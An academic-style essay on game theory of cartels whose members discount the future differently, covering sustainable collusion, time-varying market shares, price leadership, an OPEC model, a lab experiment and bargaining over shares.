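Suppose two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take all of it. Buyers purchase 1 − p units at price p. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm produces a third of a unit and the price is 0.33. The monopoly price is 0.5, but the firms can sustain it with an equal split only if both have a δ of at least 0.53, so a pair with δs of 0.9 and 0.4 cannot. If each firm produces about 0.271 units instead of 0.25, the price falls to 0.46 and the required δ falls to 0.40. The pair can then collude and still earn 99% of the monopoly profit, because a small cut from the monopoly price reduces profit very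 little.

The group might instead leave the impatient firm out. That fails in the benchmark market, where an outsider can serve every buyer by charging slightly less than the group. Leaving the firm out can work if it is small. Suppose three firms face the same buyers and set prices, and the impatient one can produce at most 0.1 units. It undercuts the other two slightly and sells everything it makes. The insiders' best price is then 0.45, and together they earn 81% of the monopoly profit. If they split this equally, each needs a δ of at least 0.59, less than the 0.67 that three equal sellers would need in the benchmark market.

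Excluding a firm costs the insiders more the larger that firm is. If the outsider can produce 0.5 units, the insiders' best price drops to 0.25, the outsider earns twice as much as the two insiders combined, and each insider needs a δ of at least 0.83. A large outsider makes defection more tempting, even for patient firms, because a defecting insider can take the outsider's customers as well as its partner's.

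### Leading a myopic rival

The threat of a future price war can't deter a myopic firm, but a patient firm may still be able to influence what the myopic firm does today. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies patient players who face a succession of opponents, each of whom plays only once but knows what happened before. Manea notes in his lecture slides, *Reputation*, that the same analysis applies to a single very impatient player. Such an opponent always chooses whatever is best for it in the current round, given what it expects the patient player to do.

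In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both players move at once, so the myopic player defects in every round, and so does the patient one. But Fudenberg and colleagues show that cooperation becomes possible if the myopic player moves first. The myopic player cooperates because the patient player would otherwise punish it before the round ends, and the patient player cooperates to protect its future profits. Side payments at the end of a round and the price leadership that Liu studies rely on the same sequence.

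Even with simultaneous moves, a patient firm can gain if its rival's best price depends on its own. For example, suppose two firms have no costs and sell somewhat different products, and each sells 1 − (own price) + 0.5 × (rival's price) units. In the one-shot equilibrium, both charge 0.67 and earn 0.444. If the patient firm consistently charges 0.71, the myopic firm's best price is 0.68, and the patient firm earns 0.446 while the myopic firm earns 0.460. The patient firm could earn slightly more this round by cutting its price, but the myopic firm would then stop expecting high prices. If the patient firm's δ is about 0.5 or more, it prefers to keep its price high. It gains much less than it would from full collusion, where both firms would charge 1 and earn 0.5, and the myopic firm gets most of the benefit.

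Fudenberg and colleagues find that a sufficiently patient player can sustain a wide range of payoffs in this way, but the range is limited by what its opponents can see. In one of their games, the patient player would like to choose at random between an action that gives it 4 and one that gives it 2, for an average of 3. Its opponents see which action it took but not the odds it used, so it would be tempted to take the first action every time. Removing that temptation requires lower payoffs in later rounds after it takes the first action, which holds its overall payoff to at most 2, however patient it is. A firm that leads with a fixed price avoids the problem because its rivals can check the price directly.

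Leading is only one of many possible equilibria in that model. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, give a reason to expect it. If opponents see even a small chance that the patient player always takes the action it would most like to commit to, its payoff in every equilibrium has a lower bound. This bound approaches the leader's payoff (what it would earn if it could commit publicly) as its δ approaches 1. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) explains that if the patient player keeps taking the leader's action, opponents can fail to respond as followers only a limited number of times, because each time they are wrong, they become more convinced that it will continue.

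The player has to be patient enough to accept those early failures. If the failures last ten rounds, those rounds account for 65% of the total value of a constant income to a player with a δ of 0.9, but only 10% to one with a δ of 0.99.

A reputation for leading doesn't always raise prices. In the benchmark market, a myopic seller undercuts any price above cost, so the patient seller gains nothing by leading. In the market where two firms choose quantities, the patient firm's best commitment is to produce half a unit, and its rival responds by producing a quarter. The leader earns more than under competition, but the price falls to 0.25, below the competitive 0.33.

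## Giving the impatient member its profits first

Members with adjustable shares who discount the future differently can usually do better by changing those shares over time than by keeping them constant. Suppose two sellers in the benchmark market have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6. The impatient seller would give up as much as 1/0.6 = 1.67 units of profit next round for one more unit now. The patient seller would give up a unit now for as little as 1/0.9 = 1.11 units next round. Both gain if the patient seller gives up a unit now and gets back between 1.11 and 1.67 units next round.

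This trade over time works like a loan that the impatient seller repays in market share. The gains grow with the length of the loan. Over two rounds, the impatient seller would repay up to 2.78 units for each unit it received, while the patient seller would accept as little as 1.23.

For example, let the impatient seller take the whole market in round one and 0.4 of it in every later round. It earns 1 immediately, and its later income is worth 0.6 × 0.4/(1 − 0.6) = 0.6, for a total of 1.6. The patient seller earns nothing in round one and 0.6 per round after that, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 5.4. If the shares were constant, the impatient seller would need 0.64 of the market to reach the same 1.6, leaving the patient seller with 0.36, worth 3.6. Giving the impatient seller more of its profits first therefore raises the patient seller's value by half without changing the impatient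 seller's.

Neither seller gains by defecting, because defecting is worth at most 1 and the agreement is always worth at least that much to both. In round one, both value the agreement at more than 1. From round two on, the agreement is worth 0.4/0.4 = 1 to the impatient seller and 0.6/0.1 = 6 to the patient one. The impatient seller's later share can't be lower than 0.4, because the agreement would then be worth less than 1 to it and it could gain by defecting.

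The sellers can also extend the opening phase. The table shows what happens if the impatient seller has the whole market for up to three rounds before dropping to a share of 0.4. The last column shows what the patient seller would get from constant shares worth the same to the impatient one.

| Rounds with the whole market | Value to the impatient seller | Value to the patient seller | Value to the patient seller under constant shares |
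|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 5.40 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 4.86 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 4.37 | 1.30 |

The sellers can trade only what the impatient one would get above its minimum share. With no opening phase, it gets just that minimum from the start, so it has nothing to give up later. The patient seller's constraint only loosely limits how long the opening phase can last, because that seller would go up to 17 rounds without a sale rather than undercut in round one.

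### Profitable trades that the members can't sustain

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, worked out the general theory for two players. They found that players with different discount factors can achieve combinations of payoffs that no mixture of one-round outcomes could give them. Equally patient players cannot do this, because they place the same relative value on payoffs in different rounds.

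In the prisoner's dilemma with profits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two firms that always charge the high price each earn 3 per round. This is worth 7.5 to an impatient firm with a δ of 0.6 and 30 to a patient one with a δ of 0.9. If the impatient firm instead undercuts the patient one for the first two rounds, and the patient firm undercuts the impatient one in every round after that, the plan is worth 8 to the impatient firm and 40.5 to the patient one. Both prefer it to full cooperation, even though their joint profit is 5 in every round instead of 6.

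Lehrer and Pauzner also show that players can't sustain many of these trades, however patient they are. In the example, the impatient firm is supposed to earn nothing from round three on. It could earn at least 1 per round by charging the low price, whatever its rival did, so it defects in round three. A higher δ wouldn't change this, because a more patient firm would care even more about earning nothing in every later round. The patient firm can foresee the defection, so it won't give up its profits in the first two rounds.

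An agreement has to be at least as good as a price war in every round. This plan meets that requirement at the start, when it is worth much more to the impatient firm than the 2.5 it would get from a price war, but fails it later. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, explains that this requirement is the only lasting obstacle in Lehrer and Pauzner's theory. As the two players become very patient, with the ratio of their discount rates fixed, they can sustain essentially every payoff from a plan that meets it.

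In the benchmark market, the obstacle shrinks as the members become more patient. Suppose the seller with a δ of 0.6 took the whole market for two rounds and then left it to its partner forever. The plan would be worth 1.6 to the impatient seller, as in the first example, and 8.1 to the patient one. It fails because the impatient seller would have nothing to lose by undercutting in round three. Leaving that seller 0.4 of the market prevents this, but reduces the patient seller's value from 8.1 to 5.4. Because a price war brings zero profit in this market, however, very patient members need only a tiny share to keep them from defecting, and they can realize nearly all the gains from trade.

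Faster punishment has a similar effect. Suppose two sellers discount at 10% and 50% a year, and the impatient one insists on an arrangement worth as much to it as an equal split. If punishing a defection takes a year, the best such arrangement is worth 16% more to the patient seller than an equal split. If punishment takes a month, the gain is 68%, close to the 74% that would be possible if nobody could defect. In the one-month case, the impatient seller has the whole market for more than 15 months and keeps 4% of it afterwards. Shorter rounds bring the two discount factors closer together, but this doesn't reduce the gains, because the sellers can spread the same loan over more rounds.

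One objection is that an impatient firm could borrow from a bank instead. If both firms could borrow and lend freely at the same interest rate, they would value future profits equally and have nothing to trade. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, report Lehrer and Pauzner's answer that firms in different financial positions pay different interest rates. The cartel partner, however, takes a risk that a bank doesn't, because no court will enforce repayment in market share.

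Price leadership can prevent defection. In the plan worth 8.1 to the patient seller, the impatient seller undercuts in round three because its partner can't respond until the next round. If the impatient seller has to announce its price first, it no longer gains from undercutting, because its partner can respond in the same round. The patient seller has no reason to defect either, because it is waiting for a much larger profit. Liu finds that price leadership can restore the efficiency that different time preferences make possible. In the agreement Liu derives, the less patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually cede it to the more patient ones. The shift is gradual because the agreement balances efficiency against fairness.

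### More players and noisier information

Lehrer and Pauzner's theorem covers two players who see each other's actions and can coordinate using a shared random draw, such as a public coin toss. In 2012, Bo Chen and Satoru Takahashi extended it to any number of players. In their equilibria, each player's future payoff under the plan must always exceed, by some fixed margin, the payoff the others could hold that player to through punishment.

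Sugaya drops the assumption that players see each other's actions. The players observe only a public signal, as when sellers see the market price but not each other's secret discounts. They can still sustain the trades if the signal gives enough statistical evidence to tell which of two players is more likely to have deviated, and whether each player is doing its part in a punishment. Theorists had already derived the same conditions for equally patient players, so unequal patience doesn't add a requirement.

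Dasgupta and Ghosh do without the coin toss. They point out that firms might have to communicate to arrange one, which antitrust law may forbid. Their plans have an opening phase, which they call a turnpike, followed by a permanent phase. If a player deviates during the opening phase, the others punish it and then resume the plan where it broke off. The punishers receive their reward only in the permanent phase, so the reward doesn't disturb the original trade.

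They also show that, if discount factors can differ without limit, players can achieve almost any combination of payoffs that each could get separately. Suppose one seller in the benchmark market has a δ of 0.99 and another has a δ of 0.99999. The first gets the whole market for 500 rounds and 1% of it afterwards, and the second gets the rest. Each values this arrangement at more than 98% of what a permanent monopoly would be worth to it, and neither would defect. But the example needs a thousandfold difference in discount rates, while the required returns that Gormsen and Huber collected from listed companies differ by a factor of only three or four between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

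Fujishige and Chen (2013) also prove that a longer horizon generally expands the set of payoffs that two players can achieve. In *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, Kochov and Song (2020) find that even players who start out alike in a symmetric game may gain from trade over time if their patience depends on the outcomes they experience.

### Who holds the market in the long run

Trade over time also determines how a larger group divides the market in the long run. In the earlier group of three sellers, the discount factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the minimum shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If the middle seller expected more than 0.2 of the market in the distant future, it could trade the excess to the most patient seller for earlier profit. The least patient seller could do the same with anything above 0.5. After all such trades, these two sellers keep only their minimum shares,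 and the most patient seller has the remaining 0.3.

Obara and Zincenko find that the most patient and the most impatient firms tend to dominate the market in the long run. Every firm except the most patient ends up with only the share needed to keep it from defecting, and the most patient firm gets the rest. The most impatient firm needs a large share. Firms in between need less, and they have given up any larger share in exchange for earlier profits.

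The pattern is only a tendency, since it depends on how much of the market is left after each seller gets its minimum share. With discount factors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55, the minimum shares add up to 0.95, so the most patient seller gets 0.15 of the market, much less than either of the others.

The less patient sellers also enter the market earlier. In the first group, the least patient seller could take the whole market in round one, then split it equally with the middle seller in round two. From round three on, the most patient seller would have a share of 0.3, the middle one 0.2 and the least patient one 0.5. This path is worth 2.43 to the most patient seller, 1.04 to the middle one and 1.5 to the least patient one, so all three are willing to start. Constant shares that gave the other two the same values would leave the most patient seller with 4% of the market, worth 0.42, and it would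 defect.

Obara and Zincenko show that the many efficient agreements all lead to this same long-run outcome. Members can bargain over who earns how much in the early rounds, but their eventual shares depend only on their discount factors. In most efficient agreements, the price stays at the monopoly level throughout. If payoffs are very unequal, the price may start lower and then rise quickly to that level.

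### A leader that takes its profits first

Ortner works out these exceptions for a cartel with one leader and several less patient followers. In the agreement that is best for the leader, the leader earns its largest profits first and the followers have to wait.

In Ortner's seven-firm example, with a δ of 0.92 for the leader and 0.9 for the six followers, the leader's best constant arrangement gives it 0.4 of the market and each follower 0.1. The leader does better if a round comes first in which the price is 0.9 of the monopoly price and the leader makes every sale, because it earns 0.9 in that round instead of 0.4. A follower could earn 0.9 by undercutting in that round, but waiting for its share of the market is also worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it waits.

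The leader can add more rounds in the same way, but each one has to start at a lower price. Each round of delay reduces what a follower's future share is worth at the start by another 10%, and the price has to be low enough that undercutting isn't worth more than that. The leader does best with six opening rounds:

| Round | Price, as a fraction of the monopoly price | Leader's share | Each follower's share |
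|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 onwards | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

This path is worth 6.4 to the leader, compared with 5 under constant shares. Each follower's value falls from 1 to 0.53. So unlike the trades described earlier, the opening phase benefits the leader at the followers' expense. The followers accept because the alternative is competition, which would give them nothing.

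The opening phase gets longer as the number of followers grows, because the leader saves more by making them all wait. With a single follower, the leader gains nothing from an opening phase, since it would earn 0.9 in the extra round, the same as under the constant arrangement.

Less patient followers also have to wait longer. The opening phase would last five rounds if all seven firms had the same δ, and seven if the followers' δ were 0.87. Taking away a follower's profit in a later round makes the agreement worth less to it in earlier rounds, so the leader has to lower the earlier prices. These price cuts are smaller the more the follower discounts the later profit, so the leader gives up less profit by making it wait.

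The order reverses if the agreement gives more weight to the followers' profits than to the leader's. The price then stays at the monopoly level. If the weight on the followers is large enough, the six followers at first split the whole market equally, and the leader sells nothing. In the seven-firm example, the leader would accept 19 such rounds and a smaller share than usual in the twentieth. Under equal weights, there is no opening phase. In every case, the leader ends up with a share of 0.4 and each follower with 0.1.

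Lehrer and Pauzner's efficient plans always have the most patient player's profits rising over time and the least patient player's falling, the opposite of what happens on the leader's best path. Their result describes payoffs that extremely patient players can reach. Followers that patient need almost nothing to keep from defecting, so the leader can have nearly the whole market at the monopoly price in every round. At ordinary levels of patience, the leader has to give the followers a real share eventually, and it prefers to do so late.

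Ortner also considers firms with limited capacity, where the leader doesn't take the entire market when the cartel begins, an outcome that may seem unrealistic. The leader sells all it can produce during the opening phase, and the followers sell the rest. The firms may already have been dividing the market this way under competition, in which case the cartel would begin by freezing market shares while the price rises, and the followers would gain share later.

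Some real cartels followed a similar course. Ortner cites the economist John Connor's account of the vitamin cartels. In the beta carotene, vitamin B2 and biotin cartels, the smaller firms were to gain market share over time at the expense of the largest ones, as an incentive to join and not defect. Prices also rose gradually at the start of the citric acid and lysine cartels, though Ortner notes that a new cartel might also raise prices gradually to avoid attracting the authorities' attention. In the US Steel case, the company's market share fell from about 50% to 41% during the alleged monopoly. The defence cited this as evidence of competition, but a leader would also lose market share if its followers were receiving their share of the collusive profits later.

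These cases are weak evidence about patience, though, because Ortner's model produces the same opening phase with three or more firms that are all equally patient. The cases therefore support the idea that leaders arrange cartels to suit themselves, whether or not they are more patient than their followers.

### Savers and spenders in OPEC

Economists modelled a real cartel with unequally patient members long before this theory existed. In *Pricing policies for a two-part exhaustible resource cartel*, Hnyilicza and Pindyck (1976) treated the oil exporters' organization OPEC as two blocs. The spender countries needed a lot of cash, while the saver countries had little immediate need for it and a lower discount rate. They calculated the Nash bargaining solution between the blocs.

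When they fixed each bloc's share of output at its historical level, they found that the blocs had little to bargain over, and the price stayed close to the path a monopolist would choose. When they let the shares change, the best plan depended heavily on each bloc's bargaining power. Adjustable shares let the blocs trade over time, and the theory suggests that the spenders would pump more of their oil early and the savers more of theirs later.

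This trade could be easier to sustain in oil than in the benchmark market, because a spender that has sold all its reserves can't undercut anyone, so the savers wouldn't have to keep paying it to cooperate. The spender could still cheat before its reserves run out by pumping more than its share. The bargaining solution doesn't address whether it would, because it assumes that both blocs will do what they agreed.

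### Do people make these trades?

*Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment on trade over time, run at Princeton with 204 participants. In each round, two players each chose one of two actions. One combination of actions gave 6 points to one player and 1 to the other, another did the reverse, and the other two gave both players nothing.

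The experimenters varied players' patience by giving each player a 30%, 40% or 90% chance of continuing after every round, which acts as a discount factor of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.9. Pairs kept playing in blocks of 12 rounds without knowing whether either player's participation had ended, and each player earned points only for the rounds before their own participation ended. Every participant played ten of these repeated games, each with a new randomly drawn partner, and partners could chat freely before each game.

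The table gives the results for the last five games. Players who took turns alternated between the two outcomes. In a trade over time, one player got the 6 points in the opening rounds of the block and the other got them in all later rounds.

| Discount factors | Participants | Took turns | Traded over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 42 | 53% | 19% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 46 | 91% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 56 | 39% | 22% |
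| 0.9 and 0.3 | 60 | 1% | 93% |

Pairs of equally impatient players had the most trouble coordinating in round one. Each player's participation had a 70% chance of ending after that round, so both wanted the 6 points immediately. A tenth of their conversations ended without an agreement. When one player had a δ of 0.4 instead of 0.3, more than 99% of conversations produced an agreement, and the less patient player got the 6 points first in nearly all games. These pairs coordinated in round one significantly more often than the equally impatient ones (p = 0.043). But they traded over time only slightly more often, so the small difference in patience mainly helped them decide who should get the 6 points first.

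When the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.3, almost every pair traded over time. In 70% of these trades, the impatient player got the 6 points for the first three rounds, and in 29% for the first two. Both versions are better for both players than taking turns:

| Plan | Expected points for the impatient player | Expected points for the patient player |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, impatient player first | 6.9 | 33.7 |
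| Trade after two rounds | 7.9 | 50.5 |
| Trade after three rounds | 8.4 | 46.5 |

So people with no training in game theory can find these trades if they can talk beforehand. Agranov and colleagues saw no deviations among the pairs with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 that had agreed to trade. In the two treatments where both players were impatient, one player deviated within the first two rounds in 14 pairs that had agreed to take turns. In 11 of those pairs, the partner retaliated in the next round by choosing the action that could earn them the 6 points.

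A cartel would find it harder to keep such an agreement. In this game, a player who is supposed to get 1 point can't gain by deviating while the other player sticks to the plan, because both would then get nothing. But a seller with a small market share can gain a lot by undercutting. The impatient players also had almost nothing at stake in the later rounds, because by round four there was less than a 3% chance that their points still counted. An impatient seller cares about its current profit in every round. The experiment shows that people recognize the gains from trading over time, but it doesn't test whether an impatient member would resist the temptation that makes Lehrer and Pauzner's trades fail.

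It is also unclear why most of the patient players conceded a third round. Agranov and colleagues measure efficiency as the sum of the two players' average payoffs per round, which is highest when the patient player concedes two rounds. Conceding a third gives the impatient player about half a point and takes about four from the patient one. Fairness doesn't seem to be the reason, since fewer than 5% of the participants in this treatment mentioned it when they explained their choices.

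## Whether patience earns a larger or a smaller share in bargaining

A group that can collude can usually sustain many divisions of the profit, and its members have to agree on one. For example, sellers with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6 can sustain any constant split that gives the more patient seller between 10% and 60% of the market. Andersson quotes a 2002 survey of cartels by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, who found that about a quarter of cartel episodes ended because of bargaining problems, and that such problems were much more likely than secret cheating to undermine collusion.

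Patience affects a seller's share in two opposite ways. A patient seller loses less from delay, so it can hold out for a larger share. But an impatient seller will undercut its partner if its share is too small, so the partner must leave it enough to prevent that.

### Alternating offers

Most economists who model bargaining start from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). In its model, two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer one round later. They can alternate offers forever, but a slice received one round later is worth only δ times as much, and they get nothing if they never agree.

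Leave the incentive constraint aside for now. Let the patient player, with discount factor δ₁, keep x when it proposes, and let the impatient player, with δ₂, keep y when it proposes. A player accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much as waiting a round and proposing a split itself. The patient player therefore has to offer δ₂y, and the impatient player has to offer δ₁x. Neither offers more than necessary, so

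1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the patient player's share when it proposes:

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

The share rises with the proposer's own patience and falls with the other player's. Rubinstein proved that no other split is possible if the players believe only threats that would be rational to carry out. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. It uses the same reasoning to work out the best and worst outcomes a player could get in any equilibrium, and shows that they are equal. The players agree in the first round because both know what they would get by waiting.

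If both players have the same discount factor δ, the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), which is slightly more than half. This advantage disappears as the time between offers shrinks, and the patient player's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ is the patient player's yearly discount rate and r₂ is the other player's. A firm that discounts at 10% a year gets 83% when it bargains with one that discounts at 50%. It would also get 83% if the rates were 1% and 5%, because only their ratio matters.

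The result is more extreme if each round of talks costs each player a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the pie. Rubinstein shows that the proposer then gets the whole pie if its cost is lower than the other player's, however small the difference. If its cost is higher, it gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost per round.

### Adding the incentive constraint

Andersson combines Rubinstein's bargaining model with the benchmark market. Before collusion begins, two firms take turns proposing a price and a division of the market. They propose only agreements that both would keep, and they can't reopen an agreement. Neither gains from a price below the monopoly price, so they settle on that price immediately and bargain only over shares.

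The firm responding to an offer must now get the larger of its minimum share and what it could expect by waiting. Binmore and colleagues report a similar result for bargainers who can leave and take an outside offer. The outside offer has no effect if it is worth less than the player would get by bargaining. If it is worth more, the other player matches it exactly.

The table shows the impatient firm's share for three pairs. The second column ignores the incentive constraint and lets the patient firm propose.

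| Discount factors | Bargaining alone | Minimum share | Result if the patient firm proposes | Result if the impatient firm proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 31% | 10% | 31% | 34% |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 13% | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 4% | 70% | 70% | 73% |

When both firms are patient and not too different, as in the first pair, the minimum shares do not affect the split. The patient firm gets about 69% if it proposes, the same share as in Rubinstein's game.

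In the other two pairs, one firm is much less patient than its partner. The patient firm would like to offer 13% in one pair and 4% in the other, but the impatient firm would undercut it at those shares, so the patient firm has to offer 40% and 70%. If the impatient firm proposes, it gets slightly more than its minimum. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, the patient firm can refuse and get 60% a round later, which is worth 54% to it now, so the impatient firm has to offer 54% and keeps 46%.

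Andersson's third region contains pairs in which both firms are impatient. With discount factors of 0.55 and 0.5, each firm would rather accept the minimum share it needs to stay in the agreement now than wait to make its own offer. The more patient firm keeps 50% if it proposes, and the less patient firm keeps 55% if it does. This region should be somewhat larger than Andersson draws it. With discount factors of 0.7 and 0.4, the less patient firm must offer its partner 30% to keep it in the agreement, but Andersson's formula gives 28%.

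So patient firms do concede larger shares, but only relative to the split that bargaining alone would produce. If the patient firm proposes, the impatient one gets more than half only when its minimum share is above half, which requires its δ to be below 0.5. If the impatient firm proposes, it can also get more than half when its δ is somewhat higher, or when the two firms are almost equally patient and it benefits from moving first.

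Andersson (2008), in *Bargaining and Communication in Games*, claims that the most patient firm earns the higher profit even when the least patient firm has the larger market share. In the pair with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, the patient firm's 30% is worth 3 to it, and the impatient firm's 70% is worth only 1. The higher profit is weak evidence of who won the bargaining, since any income is worth more to a patient firm. The claim can also fail when the impatient firm proposes first. For example, with discount factors of 0.55 and 0.5, the agreement is worth 1 to the patient firm and 1.1 to the impatient one.

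### Which effect is stronger among real firms

Andersson uses the same δ for a round of talks and for the time it takes to punish a defection. In practice, firms may exchange offers within days but need months to notice that a rival is undercutting them. With fast offers, the bargaining shares depend only on the ratio of the discount rates. The minimum share depends on the impatient firm's own rate and on the delay before punishment, so it is small when punishment is fast.

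For example, fast bargaining between two firms with required returns of 8% and 27.5%, the 5th and 95th percentiles in Gormsen and Huber's data on listed companies, would give the impatient firm about 24% of the market. Its minimum share is 22% if punishment takes a year and 2% if it takes a month. Even for this unusually uneven pair, the minimum exceeds the bargained share only if a defector can expect to go unpunished for more than about 13 months. If discount rates alone determine how patient firms are, the more patient firm should usually get the larger share. The impatient firm gets most of the market only if it has some stronger reason to ignore the future, such as a manager who is about to leave.

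### When becoming more patient costs a firm market share

A firm's share can rise or fall as it becomes more patient. Suppose the patient firm has a discount factor δ of 0.9 and makes the proposal. The table shows the other firm's share as its own δ rises.

| Other firm's δ | Its market share |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.76 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 47% |

Up to a discount factor of about 0.76, the firm gets exactly its minimum share, which falls as it becomes more patient. Above that, it gets more than its minimum, and extra patience makes it a tougher bargainer. Andersson (2008) presents this reversal as the main result in the published version of the model, *On the role of patience in collusive Bertrand duopolies*. The reversal gives a principal a reason to care how patient its agent is before the talks begin.

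If both firms are patient and similar, the proposer's share rises as it becomes more patient and falls as its partner does. If the partner gets only the minimum share that keeps it in the agreement, the proposer gains nothing from becoming more patient, because it can't lower its offer any further. It does gain if its partner becomes more patient, because that minimum then falls.

An impatient firm that proposes to a much more patient one usually loses share when either firm becomes more patient. If its discount factor is 0.6 and its partner's is 0.9, it keeps 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 46%. If its own discount factor rises to 0.7, it keeps only 37%. The firm is better at waiting, but its partner can also offer it less in the next round, and the second effect is larger.

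The minimum share can matter even when both firms are very patient. A firm with a δ of 0.90 that faces one with 0.99 would get 8% from bargaining alone, so its minimum of 10% applies. But this minimum raises its share by less than two percentage points, compared with 66 points for the firm with a δ of 0.3.

### Harrington's equal split

Harrington reached a different answer in 1989 with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the members' gains over competition. As Andersson describes the result, two firms split the market equally whenever both have a δ above one half, even if one is far more patient.

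The reason is that a constant share s is worth s/(1 − δ) to a firm. The product of the two firms' gains is

s₁s₂/((1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)).

The shares don't affect the denominator, so an equal split, which maximizes s₁s₂, also maximizes the product. The discount factors change this split only if one firm's minimum share is above one half. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, the best sustainable split gives the patient firm 30% and the other firm 70%, the same as when the patient firm proposes in Andersson's model. With 0.9 and 0.6, Harrington's split is equal, while in Andersson's model the patient firm gets 54% or 60%.

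Hattori attributes to Harrington an ordering in which less patient firms get larger quotas. That ordering holds only in a weaker form here. With discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, maximizing the product gives the least patient firm its minimum of 50% and the other two 25% each, even though one of them is more patient than the other.

Andersson objects that there is no reason to expect unequal firms to reach an equal agreement. Patience does not affect the calculation because Harrington considers only constant shares. With constant shares, a firm's discount factor only rescales its profits, which does not change the Nash solution. Andersson argues that anything that makes the firms unequal should affect the product they maximize.

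But the equal split makes sense if the firms hurry to agree because they fear that the talks will break down, rather than because they are impatient. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compare two models of alternating offers, one in which the players dislike delay and one in which they fear a breakdown. In both models, the outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small. When the players are unequally impatient, that solution gives the patient player more weight, which produces the 83%. A risk of breakdown threatens both players equally, so it leads to the equal split.

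Cartel talks are illegal, and a leak or an investigation could end them at any moment. This risk in effect adds to both firms' discount rates during the talks. If the firms that discount at 10% and 50% a year exchange offers quickly, a 5% chance each month that the talks collapse for good lowers the patient firm's share from 83% to 61%. As the risk grows, the split approaches one half.

The economist Rasmusen derives an equal split from a model in which players choose how tough to be, and being tougher makes bargaining more likely to break down. A player with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough.

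Concern for fairness may also push people towards equal shares. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports a laboratory test with unequal discount factors in which fairness, learning and rationality all affected the outcome. Players seemed to adjust their opening proposals to what they had agreed in the previous round of the experiment, and the size of the adjustments could be explained only by including a bias towards refusing unequal offers. Managers with large profits at stake may care less about fairness than laboratory participants do.

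A stronger objection to the equal split is that both firms can do better if their shares change over time. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, the equal split is worth 5 to the patient firm and 1.25 to the impatient one. If the impatient firm instead gets the whole market in the first round and 40% afterwards, these values rise to 5.4 and 1.6.

If the firms apply Nash's rule to all such plans, the impatient firm gets the whole market for two rounds, about two thirds of it in the third, and 40% from then on. The plan is worth about 4.6 to the patient firm and 2.1 to the impatient one. Discount factors now affect the outcome, as Andersson thinks they should, but the change favours the impatient firm, because giving it early profits raises its payoff with relatively little loss to the patient firm.

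### Final offers

If only one firm can make an offer, and its partner must accept or give up on collusion, the proposer keeps everything except its partner's minimum share. A proposer with a δ of 0.95 then gets 90% when its partner has a δ of 0.90, compared with 69% when offers alternate. It gains nothing from being the only proposer when its partner has a δ of 0.6 or 0.3, because such a partner gets only its minimum even when offers alternate.

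An impatient firm gains much more from making the final offer. In the pair with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, it would keep 90% of the market and leave its patient partner 10%. Patience doesn't help a firm that can't make a counteroffer, and it lowers the share the firm must get.

Ortner gives a patient leader this power and supports the assumption with examples of cartels that large firms started. In the lysine cartel, for instance, executives from the US producer ADM helped organize the meetings and initiate the agreement. But a firm that calls the meeting can't necessarily stop the others from making counteroffers.

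Binmore and colleagues doubt that bargainers can easily make an offer final. A firm whose offer is refused usually still prefers to keep talking, so its partner has no reason to believe its threat to leave. They add that when a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, as in most face-to-face talks, the other player always has a chance to save the deal. When a player can instead leave as soon as its own offer is refused, as on the telephone, Shaked found that the other player believes the threat in some equilibria but not in others.

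Competition during the talks can also matter. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, by Busch and Wen, shows that if players keep playing some game while they negotiate, there may be many equilibria, including ones with long delays. Andersson finds that this doesn't happen in the benchmark market. If one firm earned any profit during the talks, its rival would be tempted to undercut it, and the firm could never gain enough to compensate the rival for holding back. The firms therefore compete at zero profit until they agree, and they agree immediately. This doesn't explain the failed talks in Levenstein and Suslow's survey, which may happen because real firms don't know how patient their rivals are.

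### Reopening the agreement

The firms in Andersson's model can't change their agreement later, but no court would stop real cartel members from doing so. This may not matter much when shares are constant, because if nothing has changed, new talks start from the same position as the old ones and should lead to a similar split.

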